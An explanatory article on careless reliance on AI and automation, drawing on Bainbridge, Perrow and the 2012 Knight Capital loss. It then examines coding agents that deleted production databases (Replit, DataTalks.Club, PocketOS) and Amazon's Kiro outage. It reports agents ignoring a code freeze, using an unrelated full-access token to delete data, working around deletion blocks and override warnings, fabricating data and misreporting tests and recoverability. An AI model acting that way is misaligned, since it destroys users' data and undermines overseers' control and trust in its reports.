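# Careless misuse of AI by well-intentioned users, and the cascading failures it can cause

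## Careless misuse and cascading failure, with Knight Capital's 2012 loss as an example

Careless misuse of artificial intelligence means relying on an AI system, or giving it power, beyond what the evidence warrants, without intending harm. A lawyer who files a brief without looking up the court decisions a chatbot supplied is relying on it too much. An engineer who lets an AI program operate on a live customer database because it behaved well on a test copy is giving it too much power. Such mistakes usually do little damage, but occasionally one starts a cascading failure, in which the breakdown of one part causes others to break down in turn, and the loss is out of proportion to the original mistake.

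The most important part of the definition is the evidence people had, or could easily have gotten, before they acted. Handing an untested system the company's bank account is careless even if nothing goes wrong. But someone who tested thoroughly wasn't careless if the system later failed because of a fault that no sensible test would have revealed.

Careless misuse differs from malicious use, in which the user wants the harm, as when a fraudster has a model write scam letters. It also differs from a fault in the model, such as inventing a fact, and begins only when a person who could have checked the fact acts on it. Accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong and could have been checked is usually called overreliance. Some accidents are not careless misuse because they come from combinations of events that nobody could reasonably have thought to test for. These are hard to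 distinguish in practice, because almost any accident looks foreseeable once it has happened.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

Writers on AI policy mostly use the word "misuse" for deliberate harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines misuse risks as those in which people intentionally deploy AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a category for malicious use, alongside malfunctions and systemic risks from wide deployment. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), writers who sort risks by intent often use only two categories, accident and misuse. Careless users fit neither category well, because they mean no harm, yet "accident" suggests that nobody could have done better.

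*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), shows how the careless user can be overlooked. It divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes (the AI system causes harm without knowing that it would) and structural risks. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that causes an outage by overloading a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The example does not mention whoever put the agent in charge of the grid without the maintenance records. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the paper's scope. They argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes. That may be right for the harm they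 have in mind, which is harm to humanity as a whole. But their argument assumes that people do the testing, and careless misuse very often consists of failing to do it.

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) compare a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which a user can turn into a weapon or do damage with through carelessness. They also describe "inappropriate deployments", in which someone puts an immature system to work or misunderstands what it can do, and they hold both the builder and the user responsible. They argue that debate about open AI models has concentrated on people with bad intentions and overlooked well-intentioned developers and casual abuse, which account for many of today's most pressing risks. They don't support that last claim with a count of cases. The work they cite for it found gaps in how researchers evaluate AI systems,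 which doesn't show what causes the harm.

At least one widely used list of AI risks separates careless misuse from malicious use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses this taxonomy, which has an entry for "overreliance and unsafe use." That entry is broader than careless misuse because it also covers emotional dependence on chatbots.

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long used "misuse" without implying malice. In a 1997 paper on humans and automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They defined disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped, which commonly follows a run of false alarms. They used "abuse" for the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on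 the people who must work with it. Later researchers, including Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) in *A Framework of Automation Use*, kept this sense of "misuse". Specialists can therefore use the same word but disagree about whether it implies intent to harm.

Careless misuse covers what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse and much of what they call abuse, because the person who decides to give a system too much power is often a manager who never uses it.

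### Trust, access and blast radius

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. With AI, automation bias can harm bystanders as well as users, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives examples ranging from false legal accusations to death.

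Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in their own answers, or in a system's, matches how often those answers are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if 90 are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. The gap between confidence and accuracy often matters more for safety than the system's accuracy itself. A tool that errs one time in twenty is useful to a person who knows that and checks accordingly, but it becomes dangerous when the person stops checking.

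Bad advice does nothing until somebody follows it, but an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages as well as producing text, can act without waiting for a person. To do so it needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives it access to a system. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up some old files. If the credential is for a test copy, a wrong command wastes someone's afternoon, but if it is for production, the live systems and data that customers depend on, the same command harms customers. Engineers call the amount that a single faulty action can damage its blast radius. The company set the blast radius when it gave the agent the credential, before the agent had done anything.

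### Why watching the machine is harder than it sounds

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explained why the natural safeguard, keeping a person watching, works less well than expected. Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. This usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

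Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a year watching a screen may now be inexperienced. Knowledge also fades, and it grows only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, so manual operators would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to find out. Someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do this, and must act just when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than average.

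Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

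Worse, if a computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most operator training.

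Bainbridge wanted to keep people in the loop, and recommended automatic alarms, regular practice and machines that fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic too, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The evidence comes from control rooms, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. The analogy is fairly strong, because fading skill and wandering attention are human traits that depend little on the kind of machine. AI agents add to the difficulty because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

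### Why some faults spread

When the supervisor misses the fault, the consequences depend on the surrounding system. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied this problem after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) and a later short encyclopedia summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he named two conditions under which serious accidents become "normal" in his special sense of the word.

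The first condition is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expected, often through shared components or feedback loops, and operators have only indirect instrument readings of what is happening. Perrow contrasts an assembly line, where a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, with a chemical plant that pipes waste heat from one stage of the process to another. The other condition is tight coupling, in which parts are linked so directly that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Tightly coupled processes cannot be delayed, run in a fixed order and have little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone understands why. A university is complex, but its coupling is loose enough that if a teacher falls ill, somebody can find a substitute.

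Where both conditions hold, two or more small failures can combine, confuse the operators, get past the safeguards and bring down the whole system. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, though operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had been trained to do. Perrow claims that such accidents, though rare, are an inescapable property of the system, and that trying harder will not eliminate them.

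Perrow argued that most accidents are failures of single components that someone could have prevented, though people sometimes quote his theory as if it excused everybody. Only in a pure system accident did nobody do anything seriously wrong. He put the Bhopal chemical disaster, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill outside the theory because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. Pressure to produce makes small failures more common, and so more likely to combine. Accidents caused by careless misuse are mainly preventable, although coupling determines how far their effects spread.

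A less pessimistic rival school holds that organisations can run risky systems safely through training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* proposes an alternative to both views. When computer clocks rolled over to the year 2000, many small systems failed but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

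*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. It concludes that automated financial markets meet both of Perrow's conditions, being complex and tightly coupled enough to be prone to large accidents.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital's trading software followed rules that programmers had written, including some they had forgotten about. The loss involved no modern AI, which makes the case a useful baseline. It shows what ordinary automation and carelessness can do together, before anyone adds a system whose behaviour no programmer wrote out line by line.

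The most detailed account of Knight Capital's 2012 loss is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the case brought by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was a broker based in Jersey City, and its trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter in that code added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. This left a latent defect, a fault that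 does no harm until particular conditions trigger it. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a retail trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to open on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused the yes-or-no flag that had formerly activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" now activated the new code on servers that had it, but still activated Power Peg on any server with the old code.

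Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time over successive days. This resembled a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those work properly, but Knight could not test the code on live retail orders because the exchange's programme had not started. A technician also failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

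The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when some pre-market orders reached SMARS. An internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff messages that referred to SMARS, with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

Once trading opened, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and was about $3.15 billion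 short in other stocks, meaning that it had sold shares it did not have.

Knight's technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This was an understandable guess, since the new code was what had changed. But flagged orders could then trigger Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

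Published figures for the loss differ slightly because they count different things. The day after the failure, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported a pre-tax loss of about $440 million on the unwanted shares. Finextra's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch* gives the figure from the company's quarterly results, a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million including related costs. The SEC also puts the loss at more than $460 million. Knight survived on $400 million from a group of investors, who received stock convertible into 73% of the company. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Associated Press, 2012) says this essentially gave them control. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

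### What was careless, and what made the damage spread

Several of the steps were careless in that a simple check would have caught them. The SEC listed such checks: a second look at the installation, a retest of the old code in 2005, and a procedure for bringing the emails to the attention of whoever was monitoring the systems. The emails are the least clear case, because their recipients had no particular reason to treat them as alarms. The firm is therefore more at fault for letting a real warning arrive as routine mail than the recipients are for overlooking it.

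The missed server cost Knight as much as $460 million because nothing between SMARS and the market could stop the unwanted orders. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so trading continued past it. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, but the account also held positions from several other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the growth came from.

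Knight's monitoring tool illustrates the point of Bainbridge's paper well. It showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them already. In heavy trading it lagged and gave inaccurate figures. According to INSEAD Knowledge, officials on the exchange's trading floor noticed the odd trades and told Knight it was the source, but the computers worked so fast that there was little time to stop them.

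The failure also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Some market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. This is consistent with Knight's statement that its clients were not harmed, since the participants affected were mostly not its clients. Still, the failure did not bring down the market. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, credited recently adopted circuit breakers, which halted trading in individual stocks whose prices swung sharply, in a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS (2012). The Trade reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, which left Knight with most of its erroneous trades.

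By Perrow's standard, Knight's loss was mainly a preventable accident in a tightly coupled system. It was also partly what he calls a normal accident, in which small failures interact in unexpected ways. The moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server each did little harm alone, and the attempted repair made matters worse, as the operators' actions did at Three Mile Island.

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), published on his blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw objected that readers mistake the SEC's order for an explanation of the accident. The order compares Knight's conduct with the regulator's rules, which is a regulator's job, but leaves out how the people involved understood what they were seeing. The objection is fair, because anyone who knows the outcome can name the check that would have prevented it, and the order doesn't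 establish how the choices looked to a technician in July 2012.

Knight had a warning ten months before the 2012 loss, so the case that it was careless does not depend entirely on hindsight. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system's settings and added a line to a checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

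## Coding agents that deleted company databases

Coding agents, which write software and run commands for a user, are less predictable than Knight Capital's trading system because the underlying model generates each command as it goes. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three users each publicly described how an agent had deleted a live database. One was an investor working without a developer, another teaches the software that the agent used to make the deletion, and the third ran a company that car rental firms depended on. All three eventually recovered their data, but each had reason to fear for a while that it was gone.

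### Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours trying to build a commercial application on Replit, a website where users describe the program they want and an AI agent writes and runs it, a practice called "vibe coding". Lemkin posted about it daily on X, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* sets out the order of events. On July 17 he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, and that it had misreported a test. The next day he found that it had deleted his live database.

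Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the live system, and had told the agent to change nothing. According to the account on his company's site, SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, and tried to conceal the deletion, according to the same account. But the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the deletion to July 18, so the fake data that Lemkin had complained about a day earlier was not an attempt to hide it.

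The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data himself. He called the agent's statement a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the company's internal documentation, which suggests that it made a plausible but wrong guess. Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim about rollback in a few minutes, because Replit's public quick-start guide said that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack (2025) pointed out. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

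Masad called the deletion unacceptable on July 20. He promised separate databases for development and production, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent could not change users' code. He also offered Lemkin a refund and said Replit would investigate, according to NDTV (2025). Replit soon released the database separation in a trial version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's later documentation, the two kinds of database run on different infrastructure. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

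The Stack was more sceptical. Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and the magazine thought "production" was too grand a term for a project he had put together in days. But Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from a production database.

Replit built the agent and hosted the data, and its design did most to make the deletion possible. It used one database for testing and live use, gave the agent access to it and offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent ran the destructive commands despite its instructions. SaaStr concedes that Lemkin's team never imagined that testing and live use shared one database. Lemkin's more serious lapse was arguably leaving the agent in charge of real records on July 18 after catching it inventing data on July 17. The invented data was a warning, as Knight's October 2011 error had been.

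### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose data engineering and machine learning courses have attracted more than 100,000 people. On the evening of February 26, 2026, he was moving a second project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work involved Terraform, which Grigorev teaches. Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. It lists what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

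Grigorev's first mistake was telling Claude Code to add his new site to the setup that already ran his course platform. According to his *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Claude Code had recommended a separate setup, but sharing one saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it all again. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had expected five or six new items but saw about a hundred. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips requests for permission, so it was already creating them when he stopped it.

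Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates and told it not to touch production. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the real course platform, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed running Terraform's destroy command, which would be simpler than deleting items individually. That seemed logical to him because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the agent go ahead.

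The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the network and servers around it. It also deleted the automatic backups. Grigorev said he hadn't known that AWS deletes these with the database they belong to. He upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev wrote that the records of older courses would have been permanently lost without that copy.

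He called the incident his own fault because he had let the agent run commands he should have reviewed and run himself, relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them, and left the database too easy to delete. In the interview he added that he should have made sure the cleanup was finished before telling the agent about the old folder. He also said he was still overconfident in his Terraform skills. He does not blame Claude and still uses it, but he now runs Terraform's commands himself.

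In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) noted that Claude Code can be set to ask before taking chosen actions, and that some programmers turn such checks off to save time. Anthropic did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Tom's Hardware blamed the loss on "improper supervision" in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

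Grigorev may be a little hard on himself. The agent swapped the state file and then proposed a command whose effect depended entirely on that file. He said he would never have done one after the other by hand, because he knows exactly what the result would be. His expertise did not help because he was only half-watching the agent's steps, much like Bainbridge's operators, who have to take over a plant without knowing its current condition. AWS carried out an authorised request. Its rule tying backups to the database contributed to the loss, but it also kept the hidden copy that saved him.

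### PocketOS, April 2026

The third deletion, at PocketOS, affected people who had never used a coding agent. The company makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane expected people to tell him that he should have bought a better model, so he stresses that this was the most expensive option and that it was configured with explicit safety rules.

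The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch, which roughly means a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send Railway commands. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

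Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although PocketOS's payment processor was still billing them. The rental firms were lucky that other records of the bookings survived. In Perrow's terms, those records were slack, and they kept the firms from having to shut down.

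Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with much of what Crane says, including that deleting a volume through the API took effect at once and could not be undone, while customers who deleted one on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. He also agrees that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to choose. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

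The two accounts conflict on whether customers could have limited their tokens. Crane wrote that they could not limit them by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that can be restricted to one environment, so Crane seems to have been partly wrong. But Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. If the domains belonged to live services, a narrower token might still have needed access to the production environment, and it is unclear whether it could also have been used to delete the volume there.

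Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site for every customer. Railway told ABC News that it recovered the data from those off-site backups, according to Hoodline (2026). Both descriptions could be true if the copies Crane could see were unusable and Railway restored his data from copies he did not know about.

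The deletion happened on April 24, 2026, though some sources give the date as April 25. Crane writes that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on April 23, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives April 24. He wrote his post on Saturday, April 25.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and when he wrote the post. By then his clients were working again, using the three-month-old copy, but the recent data was still missing. On Monday, April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. The rental firms therefore had large gaps in their records for two to three days.

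Railway says PocketOS got all of its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was recovered "apparently in full", and Crane confirmed the recovery but didn't say whether it was complete. Probably little or nothing was lost permanently, so retellings that rely only on Crane's first post overstate the damage. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

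PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and it deleted a volume without confirming which environment the volume served. Railway accepted an irreversible deletion with no delay. If any one of these had been different, Crane would probably have avoided the crisis. A 48-hour delay alone would have given him time to cancel the deletion.

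### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

All three users had told their agents in writing what not to do. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, Grigorev had put production off limits, and PocketOS's project rules included a profane instruction never to guess.

A language model receives its instructions as text, along with the task, the files it has opened and any error messages, and produces its next command from all of this together. An instruction not to delete things makes a deletion less likely, often far less likely, but the model can still produce the command. The database or hosting service enforces permissions outside the model, refusing any request the credential doesn't allow, whatever the conversation contained. If an instruction fails once in 10,000 actions, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day should expect about one failure a day. Those failures will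 not delete the database if the agents' credentials don't allow it.

Instructions also work only if the agent has its facts right. When Grigorev's agent ran the destroy command, it may well have been following his order to spare production, since he had asked it to remove the duplicates. But the order was useless once the state file described something other than those duplicates. The PocketOS agent may have made a similar mistake by treating a production volume as a staging one. A credential that worked only in staging would have protected Crane whether the agent was confused or disobedient.

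Crane says that the agent broke every rule it had, but the wording of one of those rules did not cover the deletion. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway instead. A person would see that the rule's purpose covered both. Whoever writes such rules has to hope that the model will extend them sensibly to every case the rules don't mention, whereas a list of permitted operations excludes whatever is not on it.

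Warnings and command filters give only partial protection. Prisma, which makes database software, explains that when a warning stops an automated command, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and agents then use that option. In one case Prisma describes, a request about a single database field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the production database. Grigorev told Rootly about a post in which a user had blocked a common deletion command, and the agent wrote a short program to delete the files another way. There are too many ways to delete data to block each one, so a restriction has to protect the data itself.

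Permissions also fail when people are wrong about what they have granted, as Crane was when he thought his token could only manage domains. Restricting permissions is also inconvenient, since an agent with no access to production cannot repair it. Grigorev concluded that an agent should have no route to a live database in any serious system, yet he still runs both of his projects from one AWS account because he works alone and wants to avoid extra administration. That may be a reasonable choice for a small course platform with tested backups, but it would be much harder to defend for a company whose clients cannot open on a Saturday without its service.

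Crane likewise wrote that the rules in a prompt are only advisory, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce them.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action and posted the answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It then listed the principles it had violated. Crane described this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Lemkin's agent had given a similar account the year before. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate the catastrophe out of 100, it answered 95.

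Readers can easily mistake such texts for testimony. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model generates an answer the way it generates everything else, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. The conversation usually contains the commands the agent ran, so the agent's description of what happened may be accurate. But the conversation contains no record of the calculations inside the model that led to those commands, so the explanation of why is mostly a reconstruction. When an angry user has just listed the rules, some reconstructions are much more likely than others. People who destroy a database often panic, and models learn from what people write, so "panicked" is a natural word for such an answer whether or not anything like panic took place.

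The blog AI Weirdness argued that ChatGPT will apologize for anything, including events that never happened. To demonstrate this, the blog reproached ChatGPT for advising a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, which it had never done. Sean Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, observed that Lemkin had gone as far as asking Replit's agent for a grovelling letter to the company's support staff, and argued that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea.

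The Replit case gives a reason to distrust agents' explanations of their own actions. The agent that said it had panicked also said, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. Anyone who quotes the statement about panic as insight into the agent's motives has to explain why it is more believable than the false one.

Parts of the PocketOS confession are still useful. Crane says the rules it quotes match Cursor's published language and his own project's rules, and Abdelwahab confirms the deletion request, so neither point depends on the confession. The claim that the agent guessed the volume belonged to staging is plausible because it fits the task, but only the confession supports it. The full log would be better evidence, since it would show which files the agent opened and in what order. An investigator could also give the same model the same task many times in a harmless copy of the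 system, change one thing at a time, and count how often it looked for a token.

Coverage of later cases has continued to feature agents' apologies. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds and then apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that erased the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, and blamed its own "carelessness". These apologies make good headlines, but they can draw attention away from who gave the agent its access.

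### Crane's case against the industry, and the replies

Crane blamed his loss on the system rather than on one bad agent, arguing that companies are connecting agents to live infrastructure faster than they are making those connections safe. He noted that Railway was promoting a service for AI agents the day before the deletion, and he says it was built on the same unlimited tokens. The agent did not use that service, which Abdelwahab says has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Crane also accused Cursor of advertising protections that do not work. He cited a December 2025 incident in which, by his account, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent kept running commands despite being told to stop.

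Many readers answered that Crane had left out his own responsibility. The blogger genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, wrote that Crane rightly holds Cursor, Claude and Railway to account in his timeline but omits himself. PocketOS had given the agent a job in staging, and the agent reached production through a forgotten token, so the Freedom of the Press Foundation was not quite right to attribute the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum, a commenter wrote that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file.

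The critics have a strong case about the backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a company whose clients cannot operate without its data had good reason to read that page and keep a recent copy elsewhere. Failing to keep one was careless, because the risk was easy to discover beforehand. Crane's lack of an up-to-date copy also had nothing to do with AI, since an employee's typing error could have exposed it too.

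They are less persuasive about the token. Leaving any live credential where an agent can read it is risky, but Crane thought that this one could only change domains, and Railway admits that its process did not make the difference clear. Even Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, seems to have been surprised. By Crane's account, he first said that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", although Abdelwahab later wrote that the API had behaved as it always had. A customer can hardly be blamed for missing something that the head of the company did not expect. Companies often blame the user, as Amazon did when it called an outage involving its own Kiro coding tool a user error. But when the easiest way to create a token gives it full permissions, some customers will leave such tokens in forgotten files however often they are told to be careful.

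In a Hacker News discussion copied by hackernews4u, a commenter raised a technical objection to Crane's demands, asking where anyone was supposed to type "DELETE" to confirm, given that an API exists so that programs can act without a person present. This is a fair objection to a confirmation prompt, which an agent could probably complete anyway, but it does not apply to a delay before deletion, which doesn't require anyone to be present when the request arrives. Railway already had such a delay on its website, and it added the same delay to its API within days of the deletion.

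## Amazon's outages of December 2025 and March 2026

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each published an account of how an agent deleted their data. The evidence about two sets of outages at Amazon, in December 2025 and March 2026, comes instead from unnamed employees, internal documents that journalists saw, and Amazon, which rejects much of the reporting. Both sides have a stake, since Amazon sells one of the AI tools involved and some of the employees who criticise its push to use AI fear that AI will replace them.

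### The Kiro outage, December 2025

In July 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, launched a coding agent called Kiro, which the company's own engineers also use. In mid-December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in part of mainland China.

The main account of the outage is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, from February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. A senior AWS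 employee described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a blog post that user error, not AI, caused the outage. It said somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon added that it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

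Both sides agree that an engineer was using an AI tool with excessive permissions when the service went down. Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". It also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two sides differ on whether the tool's own decision was a cause. In its blog post, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the interruption brief but gave no alternative figure for its length.

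Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro replaced the environment through CloudFormation, an AWS tool similar to Terraform, but he gives no source. He also accuses Amazon of playing down an outage that covered all of AWS's mainland China operation. According to PC Gamer, Amazon had told The Register that only one of its two regions there was affected.

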